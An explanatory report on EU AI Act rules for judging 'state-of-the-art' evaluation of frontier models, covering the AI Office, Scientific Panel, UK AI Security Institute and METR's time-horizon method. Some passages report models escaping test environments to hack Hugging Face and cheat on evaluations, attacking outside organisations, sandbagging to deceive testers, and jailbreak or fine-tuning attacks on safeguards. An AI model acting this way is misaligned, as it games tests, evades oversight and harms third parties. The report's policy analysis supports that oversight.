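# Who could authoritatively establish the state of the art in frontier AI evaluation

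## What the law means by "state of the art" and why someone must decide it

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop the most advanced AI models to test them for large-scale risks, using methods that reflect the "state of the art". The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out the duty in more detailed steps. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, point out that neither text specifies how to determine which measures are state of the art, how to settle competing claims, or when to raise expectations in response to new evidence.

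The bodies that could plausibly establish the state of the art include the Commission's AI Office, the Scientific Panel that advises it, government institutes that test AI models, standards bodies, the developers' own industry association, independent evaluation organisations and the wider scientific community.

### What an evaluation involves and which models need one

A model evaluation is a test or study of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what it does when someone attacks its safeguards. Some are simple sets of questions, and others are experiments that measure how much a model helps a person carry out a dangerous task.

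METR, a non-profit research organisation, runs a well-known evaluation that estimates how long a task a model can complete on its own. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it averages the times of their successful attempts to get the task's length. It then connects the model to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and lets it work through many steps. The testers adjust this set-up on a small practice set and remove spurious failures. Researchers call this work elicitation, and without it, a low score may reflect a poor set-up rather than the model's ability. The model then attempts every task in a larger set six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it passed by exploiting a flaw in the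 scoring. A curve fitted to the results gives the probability of success at each task length. The model's time horizon is the length at which that probability falls to 50%, which for OpenAI's GPT-5 was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

The duty to evaluate covers only models "with systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause harm on the scale of the whole EU market or society. Under Article 51 of the *EU AI Act*, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, listed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above this threshold.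 The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They also warned that the threshold might soon capture hundreds of models, and urged the Commission to use its powers to adjust it.

### "Standardised" and "state of the art"

The core of the duty is in Article 55(1)(a), which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online in *Article 55*. The provision requires providers, the companies that place these models on the EU market, to evaluate the models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

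The two halves of that phrase are hard to satisfy together. A protocol becomes standardised when many parties agree to run it the same way, so that a regulator can compare results across providers and years. Reaching agreement takes time, and results stop being comparable if the protocol keeps changing, but the state of the art changes whenever somebody finds a better method.

This happened to METR's own test in the first half of 2026. At the end of January, METR (2026) released an enlarged set of tasks, partly to get tighter estimates for recent models. On 8 May it added results for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. If a standards body had adopted the January set as the common protocol, it would have stopped giving reliable readings for the strongest models in a little over three months.

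One possible solution is to standardise the parts of an evaluation that go out of date slowly, such as how statistical error is reported or the steps that let outsiders reproduce a result, while allowing the test tasks to be replaced. The word "reflecting" allows this reading, though Article 55 does not make the distinction. The Code's corresponding provision, Measure 3.2, omits "standardised" and requires "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations".

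Providers can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request and that carries a legal presumption of conformity. A provider that uses neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", in the words of the consolidated legal text *General-purpose AI models*, and the Commission assesses them. Article 55(1)(a) binds signatories and non-signatories alike, so a provider that stays outside the Code, as Meta announced in 2025 that it would, still faces the question of what the state of the art is.

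### The Code's two definitions

The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the relevant part of the Code, defines both "best practice" and "state of the art".

| Term | Definition in the Code | What settles whether a method qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | What is "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as best for assessing and mitigating those risks at a given time | Acceptance among the providers |
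| State of the art | What stands at the "forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology" and is more advanced than best practice | No test and no judge appear in the definition |

An investigator could in principle establish what best practice is by asking a dozen or so companies. A similar survey could not establish the state of the art, because the definition does not identify whose opinion counts. The providers cannot settle it by agreeing among themselves either. On a literal reading of the definitions, a method becomes best practice as soon as the providers accept it as the best available, and the state of the art is then something more advanced than that method.

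The state of the art can be well beyond what providers accept as best practice. When the Code came out, CSET judged its measures significantly more rigorous than the best practices of the time, citing a review in which fewer than half of the firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. A rule based only on what providers accept would have locked in that low level of testing. Requiring more than that avoids the problem but leaves the required level undefined.

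Besides the general requirement in Measure 3.2, the Code demands the state of the art at three points in evaluation, the most technical of which is elicitation. Providers must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that testers fail to bring out the model's full abilities or that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately underperforming. At a minimum, providers must match both the elicitation skill of people who might misuse the model and the tools it is likely to have in real use. Experts can disagree about how skilled those people are.

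Tests of safeguards must meet the same level. A provider that relies on a safeguard to keep risk acceptable must test how well the safeguard withstands attacks, including jailbreaking (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and fine-tuning attacks (further training that removes the refusals).

The remaining case concerns "light-weight benchmarks", quick tests that help a provider show that a new model is similar to one already found safe. The new model must score no higher than the older one, within a negligible margin of error, on benchmarks that are at least state of the art. If it also meets the other conditions, the provider no longer has to bring in independent external evaluators for that risk. If a benchmark is outdated and too easy, both models score close to the maximum, and a provider could avoid external evaluation of a considerably more capable model.

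The provider makes the initial choice of method in all these cases. Measure 10.1 requires it to record why it chose a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative one, and to give that record to the AI Office on request. Measure 7.6 requires it to revisit the choice by updating its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The listed examples of such grounds include a material improvement in the state of the art of evaluation. To find a justification weak or an update overdue, the AI Office would need an outside reference point, which the Code does not supply.

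### Two kinds of authority and three tasks

Two kinds of authority are relevant to this problem. Epistemic authority is the standing to be believed on a question because of one's knowledge and methods. Legal authority is the power to make decisions that others must follow or that courts will give weight to.

A recent dispute over METR's test shows the difference between scientific and legal authority. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the time horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Fithian dropped that assumption and obtained estimates that better fit data held back from the calculation. Suppose one provider evaluates its model with METR's published curve and another uses Fithian's. Each can cite serious research for its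 choice. Fithian's argument may well persuade other statisticians, but it doesn't oblige any company to change its method. The AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, could press a company to change, but its decision would not affect which curve is more accurate.

Establishing the state of the art therefore involves three tasks, and a single body need not do them all.

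- Finding new methods means keeping watch over laboratories, universities, companies and independent testers, any of which may produce the next improvement.
- Judging them means comparing rival methods on evidence and deciding which work best for which risk. This takes epistemic authority.
- Declaring the result means stating publicly, with consequences for providers, that a method now belongs to the state of the art or has dropped out of it. This takes legal authority, or at least recognition by someone who holds it.

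In the example, METR devised a method and Fithian helped judge it, but neither can make a declaration that carries legal weight under Article 55.

### Four yardsticks

Expertise, independence, legitimacy and speed determine how well a body can do each task. For expertise, the Code's list of indicative qualifications for evaluation teams is a usable benchmark. These include a doctorate or recognised peer-reviewed publications relevant to the risk, the design of a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used, or three years of work in a directly relevant field. A body that judges evaluations should have people at least this qualified. It also needs recent practical experience with leading models, since a method that looks sound on paper can fail on a model that recognises when it is being tested.

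Under the Code, an external evaluator is independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider and reaches its conclusions free from the provider's control. The same test suits a body that judges methods. A provider has a commercial interest in which tests count, because stricter tests cost more and may delay a release. But providers have much of the practical knowledge, so a body that excludes them completely may lose enough expertise to offset the gain in independence.

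Legitimacy is the degree to which everyone a decision affects, the public as well as the companies, has good reason to accept it. A legal mandate, an open procedure, published reasons, a hearing for people who disagree, and a way to challenge the outcome all contribute to it. Courts and regulators in older fields, such as pollution control and nuclear safety, have had to weigh similar considerations.

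Speed is the time between a better method appearing and a decision recognising it. Consultation and appeals improve legitimacy but lengthen this interval, and the tolerable delay depends on how quickly the models change. In METR's latest figures, time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 20 November 2026). If that rate continues, time horizons grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) during a process that takes *t* months, or roughly tenfold in a year.

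METR's original data, released in March 2025, showed a doubling about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. The choice of rate matters a great deal, so the table gives the result for both rates.

| Length of process | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | about 6 times | about 2.4 times |
| 1 year | about 10 times | about 3 times |
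| 2 years | about 100 times | about 11 times |
| 3 years | about 1,000 times | about 35 times |

The chairs had nine months to draft the Code's Safety and Security chapter. They suggested reviewing it every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. Even at the slower rate of growth, a method that was demanding at the start of those two years would be used on models with time horizons about eleven times as long by the end.

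These figures assume that a trend will continue, and it may not. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Because errors compound, though, even a 10% change either way in a doubling time of 3.6 months would move the three-year growth factor from 1,000 to roughly 550 or 2,200. The writer Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI handles far shorter tasks in real research than projections from METR's chart imply, and that the gap is widening. Naam puts the gap at 33-fold for work inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate. If Naam is right, the growth that matters for some risks is slower than the table suggests. Fithian adds that equal multiples do not represent equal progress, since going from 3-minute to 30-minute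 tasks is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Time horizons are also only a proxy for how quickly evaluation methods become outdated. They are most relevant to tests that become outdated because models find the tasks too easy. A test of safeguards may become obsolete as soon as someone publishes a new attack, while sound rules for reporting uncertainty could last for years. Replacing tasks that have become too easy is slow. Timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work, and in January 2026 METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, relying on estimates for the rest.

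## The EU AI Office and its Scientific Panel

The AI Office is the only candidate that can back its view of the state of the art with penalties. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which formally holds the enforcement powers and entrusts the work to the Office. Since 2 August 2026 these powers have included demanding information from providers, testing their models, requiring changes and imposing fines. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 outside experts, advises the Office and can alert it to dangerous models, but cannot order a provider to do anything.

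### From an opinion to an obligation

A dispute about refusals shows how the powers could work. Providers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model under test may decline a task it can do. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, it counted such refusals as successes, which guards against underestimating the model (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). Suppose another provider counts refusals as failures and reports a much lower capability, and the Office believes this method falls short of the state of the art.

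The Office would probably start with Article 91 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission request the documents a provider has to keep and any further information needed to check compliance. The Office could ask a provider to explain in writing why it chose its evaluation method, and the provider would risk a fine for a misleading answer. Such a request does not prescribe a method, but it shows the provider which choices the Office doubts, and the provider may change its method without being ordered to.

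If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state. The Office can also do this to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint independent experts, including members of the Panel, to run the tests, and can request access to the model and its source code. The Office then has to choose its own method. If it retested the model, got around the refusals and found a dangerous ability, it would have concrete evidence that the provider's method was inadequate.

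Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce systemic risk when an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about it. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers are rather poorly suited to a dispute about evaluation methods. The article's 2024 wording lets the Commission request steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, but does not mention Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate. It may be easier to reach a settlement, in which a provider offers commitments to reduce a risk and the Commission makes them binding by decision. Those commitments could include testing in a particular way.

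Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, or 15 million euros if that is more. To fine the provider in the example for breaching Article 55, the Commission would have to explain what the state of the art required at the time of the tests and why counting refusals as failures did not meet it. This ruling on the state of the art would be legally binding, but it would apply only to one company and to tests that might be years old by then. Other providers would surely study it.

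### Guidance and the Court of Justice

The Office can also publish guidelines that state its view before any dispute arises. These do not bind providers or courts, but under EU case law the Commission must give good reasons for departing from them in an individual case. A provider that follows the guidelines is therefore fairly safe from a fine. The Office is likely to question a provider that ignores them.

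The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers softer guidance on another part of the Code, the commitment on who within a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It interprets each measure by its wording, context and purpose, draws on practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities for providers and a detailed checklist. A similar report could list acceptable evaluation methods for each risk. It would need updating far more often, because a benchmark may be outdated within a year, while a sensible division of responsibilities can last for several.

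Under Article 66, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Board can also help companies and authorities reach a shared understanding of the Act's concepts, including by contributing to benchmarks. It can issue opinions on the Commission's guidelines as well.

The Court of Justice has the final say because only the EU courts can give binding interpretations of EU law. A provider can challenge a fine before the General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. They could decide, for instance, whether "reflecting the state of the art" requires the single best method or allows any of several good ones.

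EU courts would be less willing to decide whether one elicitation technique works better than another. When the Commission has made a complex technical assessment, they usually check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, and that it supports the conclusion, but they do not normally redo the assessment. The Office's technical judgement would therefore have a good chance of surviving a challenge if the Office could show solid evidence for it.

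### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, which did not settle who determines the state of the art. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the law, lists 11 changes and finds that none rolled back a rule already in force.

The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments enlarged the Office's role. The Office now has exclusive competence over many AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, which lists exceptions such as law enforcement and border management. The Office gained new investigatory powers for these tasks. A new paragraph in Article 64 entitles it to adequate resources, but specifies no amount and makes the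 funding subject to the EU's budget procedure.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU used the contested phrase "state of the art" again in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which bans certain AI systems that can generate intimate images of people without their consent. Under a recital, safeguards against such images are adequate if they "align with the state-of-the-art measures" and demonstrably work. Like Article 55, the recital does not name anyone to decide which measures those are.

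### The first four months of enforcement

On 24 August 2026 the Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The Office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation, and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

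Its most prominent inquiry began with two failures during testing. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they did this to cheat on their own evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Such incidents bear directly on the quality of evaluations, because testing is hazardous if a model can leave the test environment, and a score is meaningless if the model stole the answers.

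The Commission's public tone hardened over the following weeks. At a press briefing on 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to get their models under control and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall").

In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, announced that the Office had sent requests covering "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". According to Euronews reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Office had found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

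The Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January, and the Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

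Whether the Act applies to these incidents is disputed. It exempts research activities, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it covers models that escape during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The answer matters for evaluation generally because providers do much of their testing before release. If the courts read the exemption broadly, the Office might be unable to judge those tests until a provider relies on them to justify putting a model on the market.

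The published accounts of this activity contain no finding about which evaluation methods are state of the art. The Office has sensibly begun by asking providers what they do, but it has not told them whether their practices are good enough.

Staffing limits how quickly the Office could do so. Stan reported that the unit responsible for using the new powers had 36 people at the end of July. In 2025 the chairs of the Code's Safety and Security chapter had endorsed a staff of 100. They estimated that 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, which would leave two to seven people per company, and not all of them can be running tests. The Office can hire outside experts for evaluations, but it still needs staff who can tell good work from bad.

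In November, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell sent EU leaders an open letter on this weakness. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories object that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including evaluation results. Martino Lena doubts that more experts would be enough, since the experts would still grade providers against the providers' own standards. She proposes that the Office maintain a public taxonomy of the value judgements involved in developing a model, such as how to treat refusals, and require providers to explain their position on each. This would make methods easier to compare, but the Office would still have to decide which are adequate.

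### The members of the Scientific Panel

The Panel could supply some of the scientific judgement that the Office lacks. Article 68 of the Act tasks it with advising and supporting the Office, including by helping to develop tools, methodologies and benchmarks for evaluating the capabilities of general-purpose models. The article does not list tests of safeguards, but its list of tasks is open-ended, so the Panel could advise on such tests too. The Panel also advises on which models count as having systemic risk, and supports national authorities at their request.

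The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) asked for expertise in at least one of eight areas. The first was evaluation, including adversarial testing and studies of how much a model helps people carry out dangerous tasks. Others included cyber attacks, information security and the measurement of training computation. Candidates needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and a record of scientific impact.

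Nationality also affected the selection. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets the Panel's rules, each EU member state should have one to three nationals on the Panel if suitable candidates apply. The same applies to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which belong to the European Economic Area. At least four-fifths of members must be nationals of these countries, so a panel of 60 can include at most 12 others.

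The European Commission's list of members contains 11 people from elsewhere, one fewer than the maximum. They include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, an American who used to work on policy at OpenAI. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden each have three members, the most allowed. These limits may have kept out some strong candidates, especially as many of the leading developers and testing organisations are in the United States and Britain. But the quotas depend on nationality rather than place of work, so Marius Hobbhahn, a German who co-founded the London evaluation organisation Apollo Research, counts towards the European share.

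The members know the field. Hjalmar Wijk has designed evaluations at METR, and Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, which tests how well models withstand attacks. Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung were among the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Code, so they know where it does not specify the level of testing required. Most of the other members are academics.

The conflict-of-interest rules restrict members' current ties to providers more than their past ones. During the two-year term, no member may be employed by a provider or have a contract with one that could affect the member's independence. Candidates also had to declare any jobs, consultancy, advisory roles and research funding from the previous five years that were connected to the field, but these do not automatically disqualify them. A researcher who left an AI company shortly before applying could join,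 as could one whose university had received a company's grant. The declarations are public.

The ban covers ties to providers, but experts who compare evaluation methods may also have an interest in which method is accepted. A person who has spent years developing a test has a reason to think well of it, and a testing organisation gains prestige and perhaps customers if its method becomes the accepted one. The declaration form covers jobs at non-profit organisations, so these ties should be visible. The Panel's secretariat, which the Office runs jointly with the Commission's Joint Research Centre, can then keep members off tasks that involve their own methods. In a small field, this may exclude the people who understand those methods best.

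### How the Panel raises an alarm

The Panel's strongest power is to issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning to the Office about a particular model. Article 90 of the Act and the European Commission's implementing regulation set out the procedure.

1. Members may start preparing an alert at any time, without a request from the Office. They need reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk.
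2. At least a simple majority of the members must support the alert, which means 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The alert has to identify the provider's contact point and give the relevant facts and the reasons for the suspicion.
3. The Panel sends it to the Office through a secure interface.
4. The Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93. It may ask for more information, and the two weeks begin only once the alert is complete.
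5. If the Office decides to act, it first informs the AI Board. The secretariat then appoints three Panel members to advise the Commission on the measures. If the Office decides against action, it closes the alert.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that an alert may lead to an evaluation by the Office, or to a decision that classifies the model as one with systemic risk and so makes its provider subject to the duties of Article 55. The Panel cannot force either outcome, and the regulation does not require the Office to give reasons when it closes an alert.

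The alert procedure also covers risks from models, not weaknesses in evaluation methods. The Panel would have no grounds for an alert if a provider used an outdated benchmark on a harmless model. It could issue one if it suspected that an outdated benchmark had failed to detect a dangerous ability, but it would need other evidence of that ability. The Panel would have to use its advisory role to give a general opinion on which methods are out of date.

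### How the Panel obtains information

Advice on methods is better when the advisers can see how companies test their models, but much of that information is confidential. The Panel cannot demand it from a provider directly, but the rapporteur (the member in charge of a task) can ask the Office to have the Commission request it under Article 91. At least one third of the members (20 of 60) must authorise this. The rapporteur has to show that the task would be impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary.

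The Office again has two weeks from receiving a complete request. It weighs the need for the information against protecting trade secrets, and may refuse, but in this case it must give reasons. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task get access. Their access is for a limited time, and they must first explain how they will keep the material confidential.

Normally that means three people. If the Panel then gave an opinion on, say, how providers elicit dangerous capabilities, the other 57 members would have to trust three colleagues on the facts. The public would know even less, because the Panel withholds its opinions where publishing them would disclose business secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests. This is hard to avoid, since companies will not readily share details of their safeguards with 60 people. As a result, the Panel can judge published methods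 much more openly than methods that companies keep to themselves.

### The Panel's work so far

The Panel started late. In July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on the Panel's alerts for the 12 months from August 2025, until the enforcement powers took effect, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*. Applications closed in September 2025, but the Commission did not announce the members until 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), so there was no Panel to send alerts for the first ten of those 12 months.

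On 9 October 2026 the members held a special meeting with Virkkunen on the loss-of-control incidents, where they also discussed whether people can still monitor how models reason and the prospect of AI systems improving themselves. After the meeting, the Panel contributed questions to the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026), the companies had to report every case in which a model had breached containment and explain what they had changed in response. The Panel thus had a modest influence on enforcement within weeks.

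Work on evaluation methods has moved more slowly. The Panel first met in person on 23 November, almost six months after its appointment, and discussed the scope of its initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Commission's account of the meeting mentions no opinion, benchmark or list of methods.

The Panel was new and its 60 members had other jobs, so it could hardly have finished such work by then, and it understandably gave priority to the summer's incidents. But providers that wanted to know in late 2026 whether their methods reflected the state of the art could not get an answer from the Panel.

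### The objection that the Office is political

Critics can reasonably doubt whether a part of the Commission should settle a scientific question, because the Commission has many aims besides safety. The Office both promotes and polices AI in Europe, and in autumn 2026 it invited European AI companies to present their products to a network that helps businesses adopt digital technology. Nearly all the companies with systemic-risk duties are foreign, most of them American, and the Commission was at the same time seeking a global agreement on AI with the United States. A strict view of the state of the art could make those talks harder than a lenient one would, so even a sound technical decision might look like a concession or a provocation.

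The usual reply is that the EU already accepts this arrangement in competition law, which the Commission also enforces, often against the same large American companies. The Commission has to give reasons, hear the company before fining it, and defend its decisions and evidence in court. A private body that announced the state of the art would face none of these checks. The Office therefore does well on legitimacy, since elected lawmakers gave it its mandate and those it rules against can appeal.

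The Panel can also make political interference easier to detect. Under Article 68, its members must not take instructions from anyone, and they can begin work on their own initiative. If the Panel published an opinion that a benchmark was obsolete and the Office accepted the benchmark anyway, the disagreement would be public.

In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), a case about antibiotics in animal feed, the EU's lower court held that an institution may depart from its scientific committee's opinion if it explains why, with reasoning of at least the same scientific level as the opinion. Judges could well apply the same principle in a case about evaluation methods if the Commission had rejected the Scientific Panel's advice.

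The rules protect the Panel much better against pressure from companies than from the Commission. The Commission selects the members, appoints the chair on the Panel's recommendation, decides who works on which task and can renew a member's term after two years. The Office helps run the secretariat, which must agree to the Panel's rules of procedure. The Office can also refuse the Panel's requests for information. None of this proves that the Commission has influenced any advice, and most of the members are established researchers with reputations to protect.

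### The objection that the Panel is part-time and only advises

Members keep their other jobs, and the Commission pays them only for tasks the Office has requested. It covers travel costs, but a member who prepares an alert or reviews a benchmark on the Panel's own initiative works unpaid. This weakens the right of initiative that is supposed to make the Panel independent. The experts most useful for this work are also the busiest, and any member state may call on Panel members to help with its own enforcement.

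Part-time work has an advantage in this field because evaluation methods change quickly. A Panel member who still designs tests learns about new problems first-hand, while a full-time official who stopped doing research would soon fall behind. Judging methods also takes much less labour than running them. A rapporteur and two contributors could not test every new model, but they could compare the published evidence for a dozen elicitation techniques and hear objections from companies and outside researchers. The rules already provide for such hearings and require the Panel to publish the conclusions.

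The Panel's opinions would affect providers even without being binding. Under the Code, a material improvement in evaluation methods can oblige a provider to update its report on a model. If the Panel published a reasoned opinion that a new method reveals abilities that older ones miss, providers would find it hard to claim that nothing had changed. The Office could cite the same opinion when asking a company why it had kept its old method. It could also adopt the opinion in its guidelines, which would combine the Panel's knowledge with the Commission's legal authority.

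The Panel has yet to test any of this, and its influence depends heavily on whether the Office asks for its opinions and uses them. If the Office keeps directing the Panel to the latest incident, it may never get to the slower work of comparing methods.

### Expertise and speed

The Panel has more expertise in evaluation than the Office. It includes people who have built some of the best-known evaluations, and as a group it easily meets the qualifications that the Code suggests for evaluation teams. The Office has a lead scientific adviser and a small technical staff, and competes for recruits with AI companies and with national institutes such as the UK's. The Office can see confidential information that most Panel members cannot, which may in time give it the broadest view of how providers test their models. For now, the Office would be unwise to declare a method state of the art, or reject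 one, without the Panel's advice.

Two weeks is fast for handling an alert. At METR's latest growth rate, time horizons lengthen by less than 10% in that period. But the implementing regulation sets no deadline for an opinion on methods, and the early record is not encouraging. It took almost a year to appoint the Panel after the call for applications in June 2025. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission has faced broader criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

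Fines are the slowest way to establish the state of the art, because the Commission must investigate, hear the provider and write a decision that can survive an appeal. By the time the Court of Justice ruled on whether a 2026 evaluation reflected the state of the art, its methods would be out of date. An opinion from the Panel could take months instead of years if the Office quickly adopted it as guidance, and the Office could replace it without a new law. Nothing in the Act prevents the two bodies from starting now with a risk such as cyber attacks, where there are many tests and recent evidence from models of what weak tests miss.

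## National AI institutes and their international network

Several governments had been testing advanced AI models for years before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. They do this through AI institutes, public bodies that test models and study their risks but do not usually regulate them. The best known is the UK's AI Security Institute, whose staff routinely run the kinds of evaluation that the Scientific Panel has so far only discussed. On technical skill alone, the institutes have a stronger claim to define the state of the art than anyone in Brussels. But they can test unreleased models only if the developers agree, and EU law gives them no say over what providers must do.

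### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It lists on its website more than 100 technical staff, £66 million of funding a year and priority access to computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. Its technical staff alone outnumber the AI Office's enforcement unit by roughly three to one. Yoshua Bengio, a member of the Scientific Panel, also sits on the institute's advisory board.

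The institute describes itself as a start-up inside government, and its staff include former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with attracting leading specialists despite paying less than private companies, and reports that its tests of unreleased models have identified dozens of vulnerabilities.

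This experience includes a serious failure. In August 2026 the institute reported that AI agents (models that use tools and act in many steps) had gone beyond their task during a cyber evaluation and taken sustained action against real people. The testers had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most testing around the start of October. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of how the institute designs them. Even a leading tester had been using a set-up that it soon judged unsafe, but it published the failure and the remedy within about two months, so other testers could adopt the same changes.

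### How Inspect spread

The institute's widest influence on evaluation probably comes from Inspect, open-source software it released in 2024. An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts: a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that determines how the model works on them (for example, with which prompts and tools), and a "scorer" that grades the answers. Inspect keeps a detailed log of each run, so a second team can check what the model did or repeat the test.

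Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, and they think it could become the industry standard. This could happen without a law requiring it. Once many testers use the same software, a newcomer saves money by adopting it, can reuse tests others have written, and can hire people who already know it. Anyone who uses something else has to explain why the results are comparable. The default settings then become common practice because few people change them.

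Inspect is arguably the closest thing frontier evaluation has to the standardised tools in Article 55, and testers can replace outdated tasks without changing the rest of the set-up. It can standardise how people run and record a test, but two teams using it can still get different results if they choose different prompts or allow a different number of attempts. Testers also still have to choose which test to run, and Inspect doesn't improve a weak benchmark.

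### Evaluations that score too low or too high

The institute's research on elicitation shows how much a tester's choices can matter. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), its researchers built two simulated networks for AI agents to attack, a company network requiring 32 steps and an industrial control system requiring 7. They tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and varied how many tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, each model could use.

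With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. Performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the budget:

score ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(tokens)

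Each tenfold increase in tokens therefore added about the same amount, *b*, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau.

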